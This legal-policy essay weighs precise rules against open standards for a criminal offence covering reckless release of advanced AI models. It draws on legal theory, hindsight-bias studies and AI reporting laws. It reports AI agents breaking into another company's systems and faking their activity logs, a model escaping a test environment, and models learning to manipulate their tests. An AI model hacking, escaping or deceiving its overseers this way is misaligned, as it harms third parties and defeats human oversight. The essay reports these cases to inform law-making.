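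Every major version that a company has replaced lasted less than 22 months. Anthropic's first two lasted 13 and 16 months, OpenAI's first lasted 16 months, and Google DeepMind's first two lasted about nine and eight months. The standard would be cheaper if a legislature had to write its schedule from scratch that often, but it can reuse much of the old one. If it revised the schedule once a year, the rule would still be cheaper over four years as long as each of the three revisions cost less than $24 million, or 40 per cent of the original cost.

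Some duties have hardly needed revision. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required the company to appoint an officer responsible for the policy and to publish changes to it. A legislature could turn duties like these into rules with little risk that they would soon be obsolete, but a company could perform all of them and still release a dangerous model.

### When a test score is part of the rule

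A score written into a statute can go out of date even faster than a list of tests. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

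Suppose that in October 2025 a legislature had defined a "covered model" as one that scored above 10 per cent on the index, four times the best result at the time. The definition would have covered no models then, but by November 2026 it would have covered Fable 5.2, as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which each scored about 21 per cent. The top score doubled about every three months on average, so at a steady pace the first model would have passed 10 per cent after about six months. The top score can double only once more before it approaches 100 per cent, after which the index will no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

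Whether the definition has failed depends on what the 10 per cent mark was for. If the legislature wanted to regulate only the few most advanced models, it would have to keep raising the mark. But if the mark stood for a fixed amount of danger, the law would still be working as intended when more models crossed the mark. A test of whether a model can help a novice to make a biological weapon is closer to the second case. Even then, the right mark may change, because a new model adds less danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. For this reason, OpenAI's framework has the company consider what other systems are already on the market.

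The legislature would also have to specify how to run the test. Fable 5.2 got its score at a high effort setting, which lets a model do more computation on each task. A developer could stay below the statute's threshold by testing at low effort. The statute could prevent this by fixing the setting, but settings change with each generation of models.

### What is waiting worth?

Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that when conditions change, a legislature has to do more work to revise a rule, whereas a court can update a standard's content when it decides a case. But standards can also go out of date once courts have settled their meaning by precedent.

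This advantage is smaller for the reckless-risk offence than for many civil standards, because recklessness depends on the risks the defendant knew about. A jury in 2029 should not convict a developer over a 2027 release for ignoring a danger that researchers discovered in 2028. The standard still has an advantage, because the jury would judge the release by what the developer knew in 2027 rather than by what the legislature knew when it wrote a schedule in 2025.

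A legislature can also use a standard temporarily while it learns what the rule should be. In the invented example, relying on the standard for a year costs an extra $33 million. Writing the schedule at once avoids that cost, but if the schedule proves wrong within the year, replacing it costs another $60 million. If the legislature will know the right tests by the end of the year, waiting is cheaper when the chance of such a mistake is above 55 per cent. A two-year wait costs $66 million, more than a new schedule, so savings on drafting alone could not justify it, though avoiding the harm done by bad tests could.

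The calculation assumes that the legislature learns something while it waits. If it can learn the right tests only from a catastrophe, then after a year without one it will have spent $33 million and will write the schedule it could have written at the start. If a catastrophe does happen, the legislature will learn the right tests only after the deaths that the law was meant to prevent.

How much a legislature learns by waiting therefore depends on the danger. Hacking produces many small incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for software that runs code written by its models, and it separated risky work more strictly from the internet. A legislature could have learned from that incident without anybody dying. An engineered pandemic might come without a smaller one first. Models that deceive their developers are harder still to learn about. Anthropic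 expects AI to become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so several years without an incident would be weak evidence that the tests were working.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sequence for regulating the most advanced AI. Regulators would begin mainly with broad principles, such as a requirement that systems be "safe and secure", though some requirements could be rules from the start. They would watch closely how developers apply the principles and quickly build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more precise over time. For each one, policymakers would ask how specific it can be and who should specify it.

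The proposal rests on seven assumptions. AI risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are immature. Developers are the best people to invent better practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

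The revision history supports the first two assumptions. The last is harder to accept for a criminal offence, because a company can cope with a regulator's questions more easily than an executive can with an uncertain chance of prison. The proposal also relies on continuing supervision. A regulator can tell a developer that its tests are too weak and look again a month later, while a criminal court usually sees the developer once, after the release. If a legislature made it a crime to breach the principles but left out the supervision, it would also leave out the process through which regulators were supposed to learn what the rules should be.

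Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction. It began with lists of required controls for each level of danger, but by 2026 Anthropic considered such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and suggests that third parties decide. It also hopes that its recommendations will become more specific as knowledge grows, so the policy may eventually follow the proposed sequence.

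Lawmakers have since combined broad safety standards with precise rules about paperwork. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the riskiest models must write a safety framework and evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and what counts as state-of-the-art changes as methods improve. But the code sets exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

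California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar structure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose most of its technical content. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The penalties are civil, not criminal. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit both the Californian law and the European code. Both sets of lawmakers avoided having to predict which tests would still be useful in two years, but they did so by leaving much of the choice to the companies they were regulating.

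### Can AI do the legal work?

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology would eventually make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would enact a broad goal, such as road safety. Software trained on data about past journeys would predict what the goal required in each situation and give each driver a speed limit for that road and weather. Casey and Niblett call such an instruction a "microdirective". It would have the certainty of a rule and the flexibility of a standard.

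If this worked for AI developers, it would lower all three costs on which the choice between a rule and a standard depends. The drafting cost *k* would fall because the software would work out the law's content for each release. Developers would receive an instruction instead of paying lawyers to predict a verdict, so *c* would fall. Courts would only have to check whether the developer had followed the instruction, so *e* would fall too.

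Software can learn about safe driving from millions of journeys and many accidents, but AI catastrophes provide almost no such data, and there would be few verdicts to learn from if only one decision in 200 led to a case. A language model could reason from the statute and the technical evidence to an answer, but nobody could check how often its answers matched what juries would decide. Somebody would also have to specify for the software how many deaths it is acceptable to risk for a given benefit.

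More recent work concerns the cost of obeying the law. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply. They suggest that some laws could take effect only when AI can largely automate compliance with them. Anthropic has already automated part of its safety testing. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a system that looks for ways round the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic aimed for the system to match all the outside participants in its programme of rewards for finding such weaknesses, and judged that it had reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

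Cheaper testing lowers *k*, because researchers can try out more tests before a legislature chooses among them. It may also lower *e* by making it easier to show a court how dangerous a model was. It also makes mistakes in the schedule less expensive. If a schedule required $2 million of useless tests for each deployment, the waste would exceed the $0.6 million per deployment that the rule saves in the four-year example. If automation cut the price of those tests by 90 per cent, the waste would fall to $0.2 million, and the rule would again be cheaper than the standard.

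However, delaying a law until compliance is cheap could be dangerous. An AI system that can do a safety team's work may also be able to do much of an attacker's work, so the law might take effect only after the dangerous models already exist.

AI can also give legal advice. Marino and colleagues (2025) created *AIReg-Bench* to test how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 extracts from technical documents about fictional AI systems, asked legal experts to mark breaches of the Act, and compared the experts' judgements with those of other models. A model that judges compliance well could lower *c* by answering a developer's routine questions, and *e* by sorting the evidence for a trial. But the benchmark only measures how well a model assesses the description it is given, not whether it would notice that a developer had left something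 out.

If AI lowered *k*, *c* and *e* by the same proportion, the break-even point would not change, because the rule would cost less to write but would also save less on each deployment. The break-even point therefore depends on which cost falls fastest. If AI halved the cost of drafting but cut the extra cost of advice by 90 per cent, with trials costing the same, a schedule would need about five years to pay for itself. If AI cut drafting costs by 90 per cent and only halved the other two, it would need about four months. The first outcome seems more likely in the near future, because a developer can ask a language model for advice today, while a legislature still has to hold hearings and agree on a text. Faster AI progress also shortens the time any schedule stays useful.

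An official AI advice system could give every developer the same wrong answer about the law, whereas lawyers' mistakes may differ. Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, someone who reasonably relies on an official interpretation from the body that administers the law has a defence even if the interpretation was mistaken. A faulty system could therefore lead several companies to release dangerous models without anyone being guilty of a crime. Advice from a private chatbot would not give a developer this defence, although it might help an executive argue that they had not consciously disregarded the risk.

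Developers would also know more than the system advising them, which would depend on their descriptions of their own models. A developer who received an unwelcome answer could change the description and ask again. A regulator could record every question and demand the raw test results. But it would still need staff who could tell whether the developer had run the right tests, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the developers.

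## When does a precise rule punish safe conduct and miss dangerous conduct?

Even an up-to-date schedule of tests will fit some companies badly. Alder and Birch are two invented developers that each run every test in the schedule and get good results. Alder releases its model on Friday, as it promised customers, and knowingly leaves filing the results until Monday. Birch files on time. But the schedule only requires tests in English, and Birch's engineers have found that its model gives detailed help with making dangerous viruses when they ask in other languages. Birch releases it anyway. Under the listed-tests offence, Alder has committed a crime and Birch has not.

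Frederick Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* explains why a legislature cannot avoid every mismatch of this kind. Schauer calls the purpose behind a rule its background justification. A minimum driving age, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving. Responsibility is hard to measure, so the lawmaker relies on the generalisation that people under sixteen tend to be less responsible, and bans them all from driving. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps a careful fifteen-year-old off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets a careless forty-year-old drive.

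Suppose the fifteen-year-old applies for a licence and the official can see that she is responsible. If the official may give her one, the age limit is only a rule of thumb, and the official is applying its purpose instead. For Schauer, the limit is a rule only so far as the official treats "under sixteen" as a reason to refuse her anyway, which is what he means by calling a rule "entrenched". A middle course is to make the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule as one consideration. Such an official might refuse the fifteen-year-old because one exception would bring in a hundred other teenagers claiming to be mature.

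A rule's immediate purpose may be a proxy for a deeper one. The immediate purpose of the listed-tests offence might be to let the regulator see the results before the public gets the model, and the deeper purpose to prevent deaths. Alder's late filing defeated the immediate purpose for three days but put nobody in danger, so whether the offence is over-inclusive here depends on which purpose is used to judge it. Moore points out in *Three Concepts of Rules* that over- and under-inclusion in Schauer's sense measure how well a rule serves its maker's goal, and are not moral judgements. If a legislature only wanted to reassure the public, a schedule of easy tests could fit its goal perfectly.

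### Why follow a rule to the wrong result?

Schauer accepts that following rules faithfully will sometimes produce unjust or silly results. He defends rules on the ground that they allocate power among decision-makers, which is also a theme of his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). American police, for example, generally need a court order for electronic surveillance. Suppose an officer correctly concludes that ignoring this rule in one case would stop a dangerous criminal and harm nobody. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer make the exception, because officers with that power would also use it when they were wrong.

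The power to set a rule sometimes does not depend on who would make fewer mistakes. The US Constitution sets the minimum age for senators at thirty. Even if Congress were right that thirty-five would work better, it could not make the change alone.

Where mistakes do matter, Schauer thinks it can be right to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten, even if some of the six are obvious at the time. He would also weigh the harm each mistake does. For AI, the harm could matter more than the count, since a rule that lets six Birches go free may do far more damage than a standard that convicts ten Alders.

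With AI, the person tempted to make an exception is often an executive with a deadline. Alder's executives were right that a late filing would hurt nobody. But executives at a careless company would probably believe the same, and the legislature cannot tell the two companies apart when it writes the offence. The legislature can therefore be reasonable in making it a crime for Alder to release the model on Friday, even if the release itself is reasonable. Schauer calls this the "asymmetry of authority".

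Most societies find it hard to punish people who broke a rule and proved to be right. Schauer considers punishing only those who turn out to have been wrong to break the rule, but so severely that nobody would break it without being nearly certain they were right. This would spare Alder. But it would work badly for rare catastrophes, because a company that released a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one would nearly always appear to have been right.

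Schauer's article appeared with replies in a 1991 symposium in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*. Much of the debate concerned his claim that American judges treat rules as presumptions, accepting a slightly wrong result but setting the rule aside if the result is bad enough. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required owners of mining claims to file papers "before" 31 December, almost certainly a mistake for "by". The owners filed on 31 December, and the Supreme Court held that they were late. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), by contrast, a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will was valid and named him.

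Radin, in *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases*, replied that if Schauer is right, rules bind judges only when little seems to be at stake. Judges would enforce a speed limit they disagree with but keep remaking the rules on the death penalty. Rules would then be weakest in the important cases, where lawmakers have most reason to worry about judges' mistakes. Radin also doubted that rules stay as strict as their makers intended. People grow dissatisfied with a rule's errors and add exceptions until it resembles a standard, then grow dissatisfied with the standard's unpredictability and build new rules inside it.

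In *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, Gavison agreed that rules divide power and that judges often treat them as presumptions, but thought this gave little practical guidance. A judge who knows that a rule yields to strong reasons still has to decide which reasons are strong enough.

Radin's argument suggests that a court would hold Alder to its filing deadline, as the Supreme Court did in *Locke*, but would look for a way around the schedule if Birch's model killed thousands of people. In a criminal case, however, some ways around the schedule are not open to the court.

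### Officials can narrow an offence but not widen it

Schauer's other example is a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed". The sign is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude a bear. Letting the guide dog in seems to take less authority than using the sign to throw out the bear. Schauer warns that this impression depends on which mistakes one thinks are worse, and on whether the owner, by banning only dogs, meant to allow everything else.

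When a statute doesn't clearly cover someone's conduct, criminal law largely favours the defendant. Under section 1.05 of the Model Penal Code, conduct is not a crime unless a statute makes it one. Courts also read criminal statutes strictly, giving words their most widely accepted meaning, as Diver notes in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane between states. The statute covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", but the Court held that these words would make an ordinary reader think of something that travels on land. Congress had to amend the statute to cover aircraft, even though stealing an aeroplane is at least as harmful as stealing a car.

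The regulator could choose not to refer Alder's case, the prosecutor could decline to bring it, the jury could acquit, and the judge could pass a light sentence. Section 2.12 of the Code even requires a judge to dismiss a charge if the conduct neither caused nor threatened the harm that the offence targets, although few states have adopted that section. But if the listed-tests offence is the only one available, no official can convict Birch.

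Some agencies rely on this kind of discretion. In the 1980s the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, examined the rules on transporting hazardous materials. The rules specified in great detail how companies must comply, but the government's lawyers had few instructions on what penalty to seek, up to a maximum of $10,000 per violation. ACUS defended this arrangement because the lawyers' discretion offset regulations that were "inevitably overinclusive".

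If a legislature writes a broad AI offence and trusts officials to be sensible, the offence becomes a rule for developers and something closer to a standard for prosecutors. Alder's lawyers could no longer advise it by reading the schedule alone. They would have to predict how a prosecutor would use a discretion that may have no published guidelines, which would bring back much of the cost of legal advice that the rule was meant to save. A prosecutor could also threaten a safe company with a technical charge to obtain a guilty plea, or single out a company that the government disliked. Leniency would not help a company that had already abandoned a safe release for fear of prosecution. These dangers are much greater when the penalty is prison than when it is a fine of $10,000.

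### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on 21 July, but American state law was arguably too narrow to require it to tell anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing information.

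*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than that. The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but the behaviour must materially increase catastrophic risk and must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that this definition applied, but would still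 have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

The requirement of injury or large-scale harm spares developers from reporting every malfunction, but it also excludes the warnings that a regulator could learn from with the least harm done. KQED reported that the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the company had revealed that another unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment. If a regulator is told only about escapes that injure people, it will learn of the problem late.

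Different wording might have covered the incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it because that bill had several triggers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI also reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, although it had originally opposed the bill. An amendment would help with the next incident, but California learned of this one only because OpenAI was willing to disclose it.

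A broader reporting duty could cover every case in which a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. Developers would have to report some trivial cases, but a legislature can accept more over-inclusion in a reporting duty than in a serious crime, because an unnecessary report takes a few hours of work while an unnecessary conviction can put somebody in prison for years. The legislature would also have to decide what happens after a report. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

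Replacing precise words with open ones would not necessarily have closed the gap, since even the reckless-risk offence requires a risk of many deaths.

### Would a more detailed rule fit better?

Kaplow objects that people who criticise rules for over- and under-inclusion usually compare a simple rule with a complex standard. Since a rule can be as detailed as a standard, the comparison is fair only if both laws depend on the same factors.

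A more detailed rule would solve the problem with both invented companies. The legislature could allow a company to file up to three days after release if every result was below a stated danger mark, and it could require tests in the fifty most widely spoken languages. But the legislature would have to think of the language problem in advance, along with hundreds of others that may never arise, while a court trying Birch would only have to understand the one that did. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can meet a case that nobody could have imagined when it was written. Kaplow's objection therefore answers only the mismatches that a legislature can foresee with reasonable effort.

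Detail also makes a law harder to use. Diver illustrates this with three versions of a law on when airline pilots must stop flying. He judges whether each version is transparent (everyone understands its words in the same way), accessible (people can apply it without much effort) and congruent (its results match the lawmaker's policy).

| Diver's pilot law | AI counterpart | Strength | Weakness |
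|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane after their sixtieth birthday | Nobody may release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Transparent: everyone knows what it forbids | Not congruent: it stops fit pilots and safe models, and allows unfit young pilots and dangerous small models |
| Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident | The reckless-risk offence | Looks congruent, because its words are close to its purpose | Not transparent: people disagree about what is unreasonable |
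| Nobody may fly one if tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on disqualify them | A schedule with a pass mark for every combination of model, safeguard and type of user | Can be both transparent and congruent | Not accessible: it is slow and difficult to apply |

Attempts to fix one weakness in a rule tend to create another. Diver imagines letting especially fit pilots keep flying after sixty. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague. One for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying, and a full medical table is cumbersome. Writing an exception for Alder has the same problem. "Harmless delay" is vague, while "a delay of under 72 hours" would also protect a company that hid terrible results over a weekend. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested other ways to soften a rule, such as presumptions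 that a defendant can rebut.

Diver warns against judging a law by its wording alone. If every pilot knew that officials took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty", the vague wording would be as transparent as a rule that stated the age. He suggests an experiment in which a sample of the people a law governs would apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that matched the lawmaker's own would measure congruence, the agreement among respondents would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He considers such measurements expensive and imperfect, but a legislature could try a small version with an AI offence by sending ten cases, including Alder's and Birch's, to thirty lawyers and engineers. If all thirty answered that Birch was innocent, the legislature would learn that the offence was very clear but failed to cover a company it should.

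Diver would choose among the versions by comparing the consequences of each kind of failure. Clear rules matter most where a law must deter harmful conduct that people can easily conceal, such as the unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals. Flexible or intricate laws are better where a wrong classification is very harmful, as with the death penalty. An AI offence has both features, since a developer can hide a dangerous result and a mistake in either direction can be grave. Diver also observed that lawmakers write prohibitions more precisely than licensing standards, because a licence usually depends on a complicated prediction about a single large decision. Releasing an advanced model is such a decision, so a precise criminal prohibition is an unusual tool for it.

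American aviation regulators nevertheless set a fixed retirement age for pilots, and for decades they refused to grant exemptions. According to ACUS, they did so because ability to fly tends to decline with age and no test could reliably identify the older pilots who were still safe. The regulators apparently preferred grounding some fit pilots to risking crashes, and airlines reduced the harm to pilots by accounting for early retirement in their pay and benefits. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007 but kept a fixed age.

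Similar reasoning supports a blunt AI rule, because the available tests are imperfect and a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delayed release. But a developer can alter most of what a legislature might measure about a model, whereas a pilot cannot change their age.

### When companies aim for the gap

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers learned to split large deposits into several smaller ones. An AI developer could avoid a computing threshold in a similar way, by stopping training just below it and then making the model more capable with better software tools. It could also avoid a duty that applies on "deployment" by calling a wide release an internal trial, if the statute's definition allowed that.

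The same tactics could be used against a limit on a model's measured ability. For example, a legislature might ban the release of any model whose ability exceeds a fixed limit, and measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

A model's perplexity on a text is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, its perplexity is about 5.7, which is the average uncertainty of choosing among 5.7 equally likely words. Better predictors score lower, and a perfect one would score 1, so a law limiting ability would set a minimum perplexity. If the law specified the texts and the method of counting words, a court could check a model's score without judging how dangerous the model was.

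But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and a company could evade the limit. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting text. A company could also train its model to do slightly worse on the test passages.

A perplexity limit could become less accurate because companies obeyed it. Perplexity might track ability fairly well while nobody has a reason to manipulate it, but once a limit applied, companies would put their effort into abilities that perplexity does not measure. A legislature that tested the measure on existing models would therefore overestimate how well it would work as law.

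A more detailed rule can be harder to evade. Kaplow notes that people devise schemes to get round simple commands and that a more complex law may deter such schemes. A company can plan around one numerical threshold more easily than around a hundred varied tests of hacking, biology and deception, especially if the regulator does not reveal the exact questions in advance.

Other scholars see a reason to leave some offences open-ended. In *Ignorance of the Law Is an Excuse—but Only for the Virtuous* (1997), the law professor Dan Kahan argued that no code can list every wrong, and that people who know exactly what the code forbids can use that knowledge to find the gaps. If the boundary is uncertain, they have a reason to stay well away from it. On this view, decent people lose little from the uncertainty because they follow ordinary morality and seldom come near the boundary.

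Samuel Buell's *Novel Criminal Fraud* (2006) similarly argues that the law defines fraud loosely because swindlers would design new schemes around any fixed definition. A loose definition risks convicting people who had no idea they were doing wrong, so Buell would look for evidence that the defendants knew, such as attempts to hide what they were doing. If Birch's managers told the engineers to stop writing about viruses in their emails, a jury could infer that the managers knew the release was wrong, even though no listed test covered it.

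The argument works best when people can roughly infer what the law forbids from ordinary morality. Most people know it is wrong to trick someone out of their savings, but a developer cannot infer from morality whether to test a model in five languages or fifty. A scrupulous company would have to guess, and might shelve a safe model out of excessive caution. This would deprive the public of useful products, which is a separate concern from the constitutional requirement of fair notice.

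Uncertainty also deters some companies more than others. ACUS suggested that unpredictable penalties for hazardous transport might improve compliance if the companies preferred to avoid risk. Companies racing to build the most powerful AI may have an unusual appetite for risk, in which case an open offence could deter Alder more than Birch. Birch could also exploit the openness by commissioning an expert report before release that called the risk small and justified. The prosecution would then have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt despite that report.

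Buell's emphasis on guilty knowledge is easier to defend, because a legislature can use it without making the whole offence vague. Congress did something similar in 1986, when it made it a crime to split up a transaction to evade the reporting requirement but kept the precise $10,000 threshold. An AI statute could likewise forbid altering a model or its training in order to get past a listed test. That would cover a company that deliberately trained its model to refuse dangerous requests only in English, but not Birch, whose engineers discovered the problem after building the model. To punish Birch, a legislature would still need an offence defined by danger.

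## What goes wrong when a court decides afterwards what was too risky?

The reckless-risk offence could cover Birch, which knowingly released a model that helps people make viruses. But on the day of the release, Birch's managers could only guess whether a jury would call the risk unjustifiable. A company that has to guess what the law allows may spend far too much or far too little on safety.

### Too much care or too little

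Calfee and Craswell (1985) explained why in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, although economists usually cite their 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, for the result. For example, a hypothetical firm can spend $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on safety before a release. The right amount is $20 million, because another $10 million would prevent less than $10 million of expected harm. A conviction would cost the firm $100 million in fines and lost business. Nobody knows exactly how much safety spending a jury will require, so the firm might be convicted even if it spends the right amount.

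| Safety spending | Chance of conviction if prosecuted | Total expected cost if prosecution is certain | Total expected cost if the chance of prosecution is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60% | $70 million | $22 million |
| $20 million | 30% | $50 million | $26 million |
| $30 million | 5% | $35 million | $31 million |

The firm chooses the amount with the lowest total. If prosecution is certain, it spends $30 million, because the last $10 million reduces its expected penalty by $25 million. That is too much. If the chance of prosecution is 20 per cent, it spends only $10 million, because another $10 million would reduce its expected penalty by just $6 million. It spends the right amount only if the chance is between about 33 and 40 per cent.

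A clear rule requiring $20 million would lead the firm to spend $20 million in both cases. If it obeyed, it would face no penalty. If it spent only $10 million, its total expected cost would be $110 million if prosecution were certain and $30 million if the chance of prosecution were 20 per cent. The rule would fail only if that chance fell below 10 per cent.

Under the standard, the chance of escaping punishment makes the firm less careful, but each extra precaution also makes a conviction less likely, which can make the firm too careful. Let *x* be the firm's level of risk, *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others, *F*(*x*) the overall chance of conviction and *S* a fixed penalty. At the right level of risk, *x\**, the firm has reason to cut its risk further if *S* × *F*′(*x\**) is greater than *L*′(*x\**). The left side is the rate at which expected penalties fall as the firm reduces its risk.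 The right side is the rate at which expected harm falls, which at *x\** equals the rate at which the firm's costs rise.

Economists traditionally recommended that when offenders often escape punishment, the penalty should rise in proportion. If the state prosecutes only one time in five, the $100 million penalty would become $500 million. But the firm's total costs would then return to $70 million, $50 million and $35 million, and it would overspend again. In this example, the penalty has to be between about $167 million and $200 million. A legislature could find that range only if it knew how much each precaution changed the chance of conviction.

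Calfee and Craswell show that a firm may take too much care even if juries are too harsh as often as they are too lenient. The effect is stronger if the firm dislikes risk, as an executive facing prison probably would. Firms are pushed to take too much care because the penalty jumps at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. If the penalty started at zero and grew with the seriousness of the breach, a firm that was neutral about risk would never take too much care, though it might still take too little. Criminal law can shorten sentences for minor breaches, but the conviction itself is a large jump. A legislature could instead move the line in the firm's favour, for example by requiring a "gross deviation" from law-abiding conduct. However, Calfee and Craswell caution that researchers know very little about how changes in a jury's instructions affect its verdicts.

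Uncertainty also costs the firm money even when the firm makes the best choice available. If prosecution is certain, the standard costs it at least $35 million, so it would prefer a clear rule that required it to spend $30 million, even though that is too much. Baker and Raskolnikov use similar reasoning in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large, well-advised companies sometimes accept less favourable rules in return for clear ones.

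### Judging a release after a disaster

The hypothetical firm knows its chances in court. After a real disaster, those chances would also depend on how the jury reacted to the disaster. People tend to overestimate how likely an event was once they know it occurred, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested 76 Stanford undergraduates with a case about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause about $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee and heard the evidence before any flood, and 6 of them (24 per cent) chose to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors after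 a flood and heard nearly the same evidence, and 29 of them (57 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

About half of these jurors also heard the judge tell them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The instruction made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of those who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the others. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports more promising results from an instruction to jurors. The Duluth jurors did not deliberate, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove the case, so a real jury might be less affected by hindsight.

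*Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (Hastie and Viscusi, 2002) describes another experiment, on recklessness by a company, in which judges and members of the public considered a railway with a hazardous section of track. Among those who knew of no accident, 33 per cent of the public and 15 per cent of the judges wanted the company to repair the track. Among those who knew that an accident had happened, 67 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of the judges favoured punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The comparison is imperfect, because wanting a repair is different from wanting to punish. Exxon funded much of the wider research on punitive damages to which this work belonged. Critics objected that the participants had not deliberated, but Hastie and Viscusi reply that in other experiments group discussion rarely corrected a strong individual bias.

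*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) found no difference in judgements between participants told that the railway accident had caused $240,000 of damage and those told that it had caused $24 million. Even the larger accident, though, was far less serious than one that kills thousands of people.

Hindsight can bias judges in criminal cases too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers. Those who knew that harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent.

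*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, comes closest to testing the reckless-risk offence. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 people, using questions based on the Model Penal Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. Some participants read that no flood came, and others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths rated the farmer 0.61 standard deviations more negligent, a medium-sized effect. The effect on recklessness was only 0.33. It was larger when they repeated the experiment, but almost disappeared in a second story about a driver speeding through a junction.

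This is somewhat reassuring about the reckless-risk offence, because recklessness depends on what the defendant knew. But the researchers asked only whether the farmer was aware of a substantial risk, and knowing the outcome could also affect a real jury's view of whether the risk was justified. The results are also a reason not to replace recklessness with negligence. Developers could then no longer escape conviction by avoiding bad news, but the verdict would depend on the kind of fault that hindsight seems to distort more.

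Hindsight bias varies in strength. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants succeeded, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Since several groups have found the effect in legal cases using different materials, these failures cast more doubt on its size than on its existence.

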